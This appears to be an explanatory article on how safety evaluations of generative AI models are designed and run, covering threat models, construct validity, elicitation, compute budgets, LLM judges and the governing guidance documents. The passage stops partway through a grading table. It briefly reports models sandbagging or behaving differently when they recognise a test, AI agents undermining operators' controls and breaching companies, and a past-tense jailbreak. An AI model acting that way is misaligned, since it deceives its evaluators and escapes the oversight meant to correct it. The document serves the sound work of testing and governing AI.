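# Safety evaluation of generative AI models: recommended practices and their use in governance

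## What a safety evaluation is, and who writes the guidance

A safety evaluation of a generative AI model is a structured test that gathers evidence on whether the model could cause or enable harm. Generative models are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, images or other data and produce new material of the same kind, such as an answer, a picture or software. Possible harms range from bad medical advice to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes, universities and private testing firms also run evaluations. Since 2023, several governments, an industry body and an international network of state institutes have published guidance on this testing, and European Union law now requires the makers of the most capable models to do it.

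Evaluators distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the model with its tools, filters and interface. A chatbot on a website is a system. One model can be used in many systems, and a result for one system may not hold for another.

### What the different tests measure

Suppose a homework tutor is built on a language model, and the harm to avoid is that it does pupils' work for them. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, such as whether it can solve quadratic equations at all. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers, such as 500 algebra problems and an answer key. When the answers run to paragraphs, they often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades against written criteria. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way,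 for example how many of 1,000 pupils who ask for a hint get the whole solution.

The tutor may also have safeguards, technical measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as a filter that blocks finished essays. In red teaming, people or programs probe a model adversarially to find failures. Testers could pose as pupils and try to talk the tutor into writing the essay anyway. An agent evaluation tests a system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Testers could have the tutor build a revision timetable in a mock calendar inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes do no damage. An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance over existing resources. For example, one group of pupils could revise with web search and another with web search and the tutor, and both would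 sit the same exam.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts such tests by whether they measure a model's capability or its usefulness. A benchmark can show that a model gives correct answers but not that the answers help anybody, since a short web search may turn up the same facts. CSET adds that a model can help a would-be attacker by lowering the barrier (the same result, faster or with less skill) or raising the ceiling (a more harmful result than the person could otherwise have achieved).

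A capable model, a willing model and a weakly safeguarded system are therefore different findings, where "willing" refers only to how often the model complies when tested. A tutor that cannot write a decent essay is no threat to homework, even if it tries every time. If a tutor writes excellent essays but refuses 99 requests in 100, a pupil who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one essay, assuming the attempts are independent. A tutor whose model complies every time may still be safe in practice if the filter catches the essays.

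The remedies differ too. A developer can retrain a model that complies too often or fix a filter that lets too much through, but the underlying ability usually remains in the model. That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot recall such models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. Mixing up the findings also distorts the measurement. If an evaluator marks refusals as wrong answers on a capability benchmark, a cautious model will appear less capable than it is.

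DualChem, a recent chemistry benchmark, shows how far the findings can diverge. The company Scale AI developed it with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. (The US government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 leading models on 600 questions about chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. Accuracy, which is a finding about capability, was generally around 50%, and about 67% for the best models. Scale also had a finding about propensity: models mostly answered questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dual-use, and their refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, speaks of studying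 the uplift a novice could get. Measuring uplift in the stricter sense would require testing novices, some of them working without a model, as well as the models themselves.

In practice, an evaluation uses several of these tests in order. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help an unskilled person break into a small firm's computers. The evaluators first write down who might do the harm and how, then pick a relevant ability they can test, such as finding known flaws in a web server. They choose a benchmark of practice break-ins and check whether its answers have leaked into the model's training data. They then do elicitation, adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows the ability they want to measure. They run every task several times in a sandbox and read the records for cheating and technical faults. If the model solves 70% of the tasks, they can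 conclude little from that figure until they know how well novices do with a search engine, so they may add an uplift study. Red teamers then attack the finished system with its filters switched on. Finally, the company compares the evidence with its frontier safety framework, its published rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. It then releases the model, strengthens the safeguards and tests again, or holds the model back.

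### How well test results predict real-world behaviour

Every step in that sequence uses a stand-in for the real harm, because evaluators do not cause harms such as biological attacks in order to test for them. Bengio and colleagues find an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Their report reviews the research and was written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

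Part of the problem is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, which inflates its score. In experiments, models have also performed worse when being evaluated than at other times, which researchers call sandbagging.

A sound score can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. This one study of deliberately altered models shows that a standard benchmark can miss a large change in behaviour, but not how often that happens in commercial products. A second study, in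 a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies among more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had done well on benchmarks. Testers also cannot foresee every use. In one case, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

Shortcuts make a model look more able than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less able. A model can also look less able if it recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Because the errors run in both directions, an evaluator cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin to the score. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, and the leading models have changed a good deal since. But there is little reason to expect this to have closed the gap, because better models do not fix poorly built questions or tests that miss unforeseen uses.

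The tests are still useful. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, even though it had not shown that they would.

### Guidance, standards, codes and laws

Documents that tell evaluators how to test differ greatly in legal force, and their titles are a poor guide to it.

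Voluntary guidance is advice published by an agency or industry body, and an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. A consensus standard is a specification that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, adopts after interested parties negotiate and agree on the text. It is also voluntary at first, but buyers can write it into contracts and legislators can refer to it in statutes, which makes it binding on those covered. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies choose to sign, and its force depends on what backs it. The EU's code is backed by a law, the AI Act, and signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under that law. A company that doesn't sign still has those duties and must show compliance by other means. A law binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties for breach.

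NIST is a standards agency, but its documents on AI evaluation are voluntary guidelines, not consensus standards. Bengio and colleagues describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### The main documents

The earliest of the main documents is a catalogue of existing tests for language models, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published as a draft for discussion in October 2023. It is for developers and testers and has no legal force.

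The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, published the next guidance in 2024. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is a short brief based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member firms. It advises evaluators to test whole systems as well as models, under both ordinary use and deliberate attack, and to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a system adds beyond what a web search already offers. The advice is sensible but not binding. Because it comes from companies describing their own practice, it is better evidence of what developers will accept than of what works.

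The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it under the European Commission's AI Office for companies that provide general-purpose models. The evaluation requirements are in its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable of those models. The Code is the only one of these documents directly linked to legal duties.

CAISI released the draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, identifies the main audience as technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, whether as developers, deployers or third-party testers. The practices are voluntary, and NIST describes them as preliminary.

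In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators. These are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's tests. The network is a group of government bodies with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed the name.

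The Network and NIST agree, but their opinions are not independent. The Network openly builds on NIST AI 800-2. In December 2025, before either document appeared, CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego to discuss automated testing. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft of NIST AI 800-2.

Singapore's catalogue lists other people's tests. The remaining four documents give advice or set requirements on method, and their reach varies:

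| Type of evaluation | Frontier Model Forum brief | EU Code of Practice | NIST AI 800-2 | International Network document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability benchmarks | General advice | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| Agent tests | No specific advice | Yes | Yes, if automated | Excluded |
| Propensity tests | No specific advice | Yes | Partly | Excluded |
| Red teaming | General advice | Yes | No | Excluded |
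| Uplift studies | Comparison with web search only | Yes | No | Excluded |

"Yes" in the Code column means that the Code allows or requires companies to use the method, not that it explains how. The International Network also leaves out assessments that need specialist judgement, the development of new tests, and the interpretation of results. Leaving out interpretation is a major omission because much of the evaluation gap comes from reading too much into a score.

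Detailed advice therefore concentrates on automated benchmarks, the target of much of Bengio and colleagues' criticism. NIST recommends these tests particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, and the Network expects new evaluators to start with them. The Network also warns that evaluators who decide to automate marking tend to shift towards testing what a machine can mark.

Two later NIST drafts go beyond benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced in August, presents a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment of any kind of AI system around its own goals. NIST opened the other draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment from 24 November until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.

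## Choosing what to test

Before an evaluator can test a model, someone has to pick a particular harm, work out how a model could contribute to it, and find a part of that process that a test can measure, because no test covers danger in general. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, since even a carefully run test does not help if it measures the wrong ability.

### From a feared harm to a test

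The company in the earlier example wants to know whether its new model would help an unskilled person break into a small firm's computers. "Cyber misuse" is too broad to test, so the evaluators begin with a risk scenario, a short account of how the harm would happen. In this scenario, a criminal gets into an accounting firm's network through its web server, encrypts the client files and demands a ransom. The evaluators then describe the actor as one person with a laptop, a few weeks to spare and no security training. The scenario and the description of the actor together form a threat model, a written account of who might do the harm, how, and with what resources.

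Next they look for the bottleneck, the step at which this actor would fail without help. The criminal has to find an exposed server, identify a flaw in its software, get attack code for that flaw to work, reach the firm's other machines and encrypt the files. Free scanning tools already help with finding servers and flaws. Suppose security specialists advise that novices usually get stuck on the attack code, because it often fails at first and they cannot tell why. A model that only helps with scanning would then add little danger, while one that can repair attack code would remove the main obstacle. For a state hacking unit, which employs people who can repair attack code, the bottleneck may instead be finding flaws nobody has discovered yet.

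The bottleneck determines the measurement construct, which is the ability or behaviour that the test should measure. Here, it is the ability to get attack code for a known flaw working on an unfamiliar server by diagnosing failed attempts. The test items could be 50 practice servers in a sandbox, each with a known flaw and a slightly different configuration. The model gets a command line and a time limit, and it passes an item if it retrieves a file the evaluators have hidden on the server.

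If the model passes 35 of the 50, the evaluators can claim that, with these tools and this much time, it exploits known flaws on about 70% of undefended servers of this kind. They cannot yet claim that it lets novices extort accounting firms, because no novice directed the model, no security staff tried to stop it, and the test covered one step of five.

Now suppose the company had instead used a knowledge quiz, which is much cheaper, and the model had answered 95% of 200 multiple-choice questions about network security correctly. Picking the right answer from four options is a different skill from making code work, so the 95% is not directly comparable to the earlier 70%, though it looks more alarming. The quiz also scores each question separately, whereas a break-in is a chain of decisions. If an attack took 20 decisions in a row and the model got each one right 95% of the time, independently,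 it would succeed only about 36% of the time. Even that figure would be a guess, because the quiz doesn't measure whether the model notices its errors and tries again, which would raise its success rate, or how it handles an alert defender, which may lower it.

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on a security quiz | The model can pick out correct facts about security | Whether it can carry out any part of an attack |
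| 70% of practice servers | The model can exploit known flaws on undefended servers like these | Whether it can beat a defender, and whether a novice could direct it |
| Novices with the model outperform novices with web search | The model helps people like the participants with the tasks in the study | Whether criminals would choose this route and complete the remaining steps |

A low quiz score would be a little more useful, because a model that lacks basic knowledge probably cannot repair attack code unless it can look up what it needs on the web.

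### The Frontier Model Forum's advice on design

The example depends on knowing where novices get stuck, and a machine-learning engineer may not know. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that evaluators consult subject specialists from a test's development through its later improvement. It considers tests based on detailed threat models more effective than tests based on a vague or mistaken picture of the risk. An evaluator without security experience might well test the scanning step, for instance, because it is the easiest to automate. Where specialists disagree about how serious a risk is, the Forum wants evaluators to draw on a range of views and discuss the test's design openly, including the baseline for measuring marginal risk.

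The choice of baseline can determine the result. A new model may help a novice much more than a search engine does, but only slightly more than last year's models do. A company that always compares its model with its competitors' latest products could find a small increase in risk every time, even as the total danger grows. The Forum does not want marginal risk to be the only measure. For harmful bias, it suggests that whether a system is biased at all can matter more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

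Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so the Forum advises using several kinds of prompt for each task. It notes, for example, that a model may respond differently to a request for an explosive device than to a request for homemade fireworks. The Forum also advises evaluators to consider a range of actors, from non-experts to well-resourced groups. It suggests publishing only some of the test items, so that outside experts can judge the test but developers cannot train on all of it.

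The brief offers only principles, with no worked example of a threat model and no rule for choosing between scenarios, so a company could follow all of it and still pick the scenario in which its model looks safest.

### Construct validity in practice

The quiz fails as a test of break-ins because it has low construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the evaluator wants to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can measure directly.

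Evaluators can check construct validity in several ways. They can ask whether the items cover every important part of the construct, which 50 practice servers running the same software would not. They can also compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and that the pattern of scores should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). If models' scores on the practice servers tracked their history and law scores as closely as their scores on other hacking tests, the servers might be measuring general ability.

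Bean and colleagues examined how well published benchmarks meet such standards. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are uncertain.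 The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, which matters because companies do much of the safety testing.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school maths problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. It is weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests some of the original questions had leaked into their training data.

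They make eight recommendations to people who design benchmarks:

- define the construct;
- measure nothing else;
- choose representative items;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim to validity.

Designing a test that measures only what it is meant to measure is hard. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model can fail an item just because it formatted the answer incorrectly.

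Safety is also hard to benchmark because harm depends on people and circumstances outside the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes a chain of proxies, in which designers turn an idea such as "safety" into a set of prompts, then turn the model's replies into a number such as a refusal rate. Each step can lose part of the original meaning. For example, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and 68% used single, isolated exchanges with the model. Yu and colleagues describe these counts as indicative rather than precise.

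Tests of longer interactions exist. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026.

According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST advises evaluators in AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks, to begin by writing down what they intend to measure and how the results will be used. NIST also cautions that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers better than subjective or changing tasks.

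### NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework

A benchmark is usually only one part of an assessment. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft, AI 200-2, covers how to design the whole assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, and the final text may differ.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages of NIST's draft framework. An organisation first states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them ("articulate and organize"). It then decides what to measure and builds the assessment ("define and construct"), runs the tests ("apply and measure"), and works out what the results mean for the decision it has to make ("synthesize and interrogate").

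The resulting assessment is a TEVV-Athlon, which NIST describes as a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026), a short university notice, calls the Blocks "targeted measurement domains". As in a decathlon, one system goes through several Events, and an Event can provide data on more than one Block.

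NIST's draft includes a sample TEVV-Athlon. As another example, suppose a housing agency plans to use a chatbot that recommends homes. Its objective might be to give buyers accurate suggestions that do not depend on their race. The Blocks could be accuracy and equal treatment. In one Event, testers could send pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's name, and in another, volunteers could use the chatbot to look for a home. The Tools could include a questionnaire for the volunteers and a script that compares the recommended districts. If the paired requests showed no difference but Black volunteers still saw fewer homes in well-resourced districts, the agency would have to find out why before relying on the chatbot.

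Marks, a risk consultant, is glad there is no standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become good at showing that they have completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also notes that NIST discusses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers who tune a system to a benchmark may raise its score without making it work better in real use.

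However, this flexibility means the organisation chooses its own objectives and may leave out important ones. If the housing agency doesn't list equal treatment as an objective, it may not create a Block for it.

### The dispute over which harms count

Much official guidance on the most capable models prioritizes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is about deliberate misuse. When NIST released the first draft in July 2024, it gave as examples help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks and deceptive malicious activity. The EU's list of systemic risks has a similar emphasis.

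This emphasis grew in 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. Three US agencies have since issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

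The main argument for this priority is that a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people, so society cannot wait to learn from incidents. Testing for such harms also requires scarce expertise, some of it secret, which governments are well placed to supply. But these tests would not necessarily detect discrimination, such as a model recommending worse neighbourhoods to Black home buyers.

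In March 2026, 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), asked NIST to give such harms more weight in AI 800-2. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a trial in which NFHA applied the draft to several language models that recommended houses. NFHA looked for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from areas because of the buyers' race. It concluded that the highest-stakes choices come at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure and why. If they do not consider civil rights then, even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms.

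The coalition wants evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means a system gives different outputs for identical inputs depending on a characteristic such as the person's race or religion. Disparate impact means its results harm one group more than others, even if it ignores group membership. The coalition also asks for results broken down by group, new benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment, and monitoring after release. It wants human review, red teaming and field tests alongside automated benchmarks. In NFHA's own trial, people who checked the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

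The coalition bases its case on near-term harms, since public bodies already use AI models in housing, health care and the courts, often without adequate evaluation. Developers also tend to optimize for evaluation frameworks, so they may pay less attention to harms that the tests leave out when they improve their models. The letter supports its point about method better than its point about scale, because it contains no figures on how often the models steered home buyers. Several of its requests, such as that NIST "require" certain tests, go beyond what a voluntary document on automated benchmarks can do. Other NIST guidance, the generative AI risk profile, already includes fairness assessments. The coalition's tests would also miss some harms, because a model that treats all home buyers alike may still help a novice attack a hospital's network.

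Safety engineers usually compare risks by multiplying likelihood by severity, which helps explain why the dispute persists. Yu and colleagues estimate one part of likelihood by multiplying the share of harmful test requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, their inputs give about one answered self-harm request per 90,000 queries and one answered sexual content request per 110. (Their published table has a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from those inputs.) Most of this roughly 800-fold difference comes from how often people ask rather than how often the model refuses.

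Frequency is a reason to test for everyday harms, and evaluators can measure how often they occur. But a very rare event, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, can outweigh all of them if it is bad enough, and nobody has good data on how likely such a pandemic is. Existing benchmarks offer little help in judging severity. Only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

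A large developer can test for both established harms, such as bias and privacy violations, and emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind does this and reports that the two fields can share most of their methods and infrastructure. This makes it harder to argue that work on one kind of harm must come at the expense of the other. However, the paper is a company's account of its own practice, and smaller evaluators may still have to choose between the two.

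Both priorities also start from harms people have already thought of. Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 170 test only for known risks with fixed triggers, and two test for entirely unforeseen ones. Monitoring models after release can reveal some of the harms these benchmarks miss. Weidinger and colleagues say Google DeepMind learned from earlier releases that users were likely to ask about medical matters and employment, so it gave those subjects particular attention in its tests. The coalition wants such monitoring to be standard in high-stakes fields, but NIST held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and found that validated methods were still at an early stage.

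## Running an automated test

The company in the hacking example has decided to measure how well its model repairs attack code. Its evaluators must choose a benchmark, work out how to ask the questions and grade the answers, and check that nothing went wrong. The most detailed public advice on these steps comes from NIST AI 800-2 and the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

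AI 800-2 is still a draft: NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

### Choosing a benchmark

The Network suggests starting with a survey of public benchmarks. Evaluation programs such as Inspect and Moonshot come with many of them. For each candidate, evaluators should write down what it is meant to measure and how that relates to their objective, and read some of the items where possible.

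Evaluators also need to check the benchmark's difficulty. If every leading model scores 98%, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between them. If every model scores 10%, evaluators need a human baseline, because 10% is poor if security professionals score 80% but strong if they score 12%.

A public benchmark lets evaluators compare their results with scores others have reported, but contamination is more likely. Scale AI held back the data for DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, for this reason. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

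Suppose the company chooses a benchmark of 500 exercises. Each contains a short piece of attack code that fails and a practice server where the model can test its repair.

### Fixing the protocol

The test protocol sets out which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to run the model and how to score its output. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the four principles that NIST proposes for designing a protocol: comparability between models, external validity (whether the result holds outside the test), cost control and performance optimization, which is NIST's name for elicitation. These principles often conflict, as several of the settings show.

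One of these settings is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Answers vary more at higher temperatures. At zero the model should always give the same answer, but the Network warns that some variation remains, for example because of how providers process requests in batches. Evaluators therefore need several attempts at each item even at zero.

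Reasoning effort is how much work a model does on a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises scores and costs more, and the Network notes that this trade-off can be especially pronounced in advanced mathematics. An evaluator testing how a cheap customer-service chatbot behaves should use the chatbot's own setting. A high setting makes more sense for measuring the most a model can do.

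The Network warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities from one hosting provider to another. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, but one may store its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation) or accept only shorter inputs.

Finally, the evaluators must decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Refusals may lower the score if the safeguards are on, while turning them off gives a score closer to what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. The Network asks evaluators to record and justify their choice, and to describe any jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass the safeguards.

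### Elicitation and the three-way split

A model rarely performs at its best under default settings. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques for eliciting better performance: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and using a scaffold, a program that guides the model through a task step by step. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, advised evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use whichever performs best.

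All this trial and error creates a problem. If evaluators try many prompts on the items they later report, they will tend to pick one that was lucky on those items. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Purpose | Suggested size | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Trying things out by hand and reading the answers | 2–5 items | 5 |
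| Tuning | Comparing prompts and settings | 70–80% | 365 |
| Evaluation | The reported result only | 20–30% | 130 |

To see how the mistake inflates a score, suppose the model has a 60% chance of solving any exercise, whichever prompt it gets. The evaluators try 20 prompts on all 500 exercises. Each prompt's score will differ from 60% by chance, typically by about 2 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will average about 64%. If the evaluators report that best score, they will overstate the model's ability by about 4 points. With 130 exercises, the same procedure would overstate it by about 8 points.

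If they instead compare the 20 prompts on the 365 tuning items, the winner will again look better than it is, at about 65%. But when they run it once on the 130 untouched items, the result will on average be the correct 60%. If they change the prompt because they dislike the result and then run the 130 items again, those items have become tuning items too.

Real exercises differ in difficulty, and luck affects the score less than this example assumes if a model always solves some exercises and never solves others. But evaluators who read the failed answers can write hints that suit particular exercises, which may inflate the score by much more.

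The split does not remove every kind of overfitting. Suppose 25 of the 500 practice servers share an odd configuration that real servers never have. A prompt that mentions that configuration will raise scores on both the tuning set and the evaluation set, because the evaluation set will contain six or seven of those servers on average. Fixing this requires a more varied benchmark.

Small benchmarks are harder to split. The 50 practice servers in the earlier example would divide into sets of 3, 35 and 12, so one server would move the reported score by 8 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. An evaluator with 50,000 items could tune on a small fraction of them.

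### How much computing to allow

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use in one attempt. For example, an agent trying to break into a server uses tokens as it plans, types commands and reads the results. If it runs out, the evaluators record a failure, although the model might have succeeded with a higher limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how AISI and the security company Irregular raised the token limits on their private hacking tests. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size required about twice as many additional tokens as the one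 before.

A single run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but repeating runs makes testing expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

AISI's later article *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours. A simulated network attack that would take an expert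 about 20 hours provides more direct evidence. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed cap can also hide progress. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The effect extends to some tasks beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found substantial gains in mathematics and on command-line tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

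To decide how large the budget should be, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. An attacker watching costs would choose the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A state hacking unit might well spend more, so an evaluator worried about such an actor should keep raising the budget until the success rate stops climbing.

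### The same settings or the best settings

Testing two models with the same prompt may not be fair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse the other. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 52% with a shared prompt, but A scores 63% and B 71% after equal effort is spent tuning the prompt for each. A firm that wants to swap one model for another without rewriting its prompts should look at the shared-prompt scores. The tuned scores are better for judging which model could do more for a criminal, because criminals can rewrite their prompts.

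The Network recommends that evaluators always mark every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

AISI faced this choice in its hacking tests. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, while acknowledging that the cap lowered scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest testing each generation of models across the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve of scores against budget, which would keep most of both benefits. They warn that a shared set-up can still fail to bring out everything a model can do. A low score under shared settings is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

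Readers can make these judgements only if developers publish their settings, and in 2025 many did not. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave details. Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in its hacking tests and, in its weapons tests, revising prompts after studying failures. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per hacking challenge, but did not say which tests used some of its other techniques. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the comparison listed "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done elicitation without publishing it, but outsiders could not tell whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

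Since then, evaluators have received much more specific advice, including the Network's split and AISI's evidence on budgets. Practice has also changed, at least among the largest developers. In March 2026 AISI found that some organisations disclosed their token and time limits, though not consistently. In a later article, AISI suggested that leading providers are adopting stronger reporting practices, but it named none of them. This gives little reason to think the five silent companies have caught up. The 2025 comparison is also out of date for particular models, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several newer ones.

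### Marking the answers

A program can check whether the repaired code works in the 500 exercises, but other answers need judgement. If the model had to explain in a paragraph why the code had failed, the company would probably use an LLM judge with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. An LLM judge may mark the same answer differently on different occasions, so the Network advises weighing such judges against simpler rule-based programs. McFadyen and colleagues set their judge's temperature to zero, which reduces this variation.

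The Network wants evaluators to check a judge against human grades on a representative sample. Suppose the model has written 2,000 explanations and the judge accepts 64% of them. Security specialists then grade 200, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists accept | 100 | 10 | 110 |
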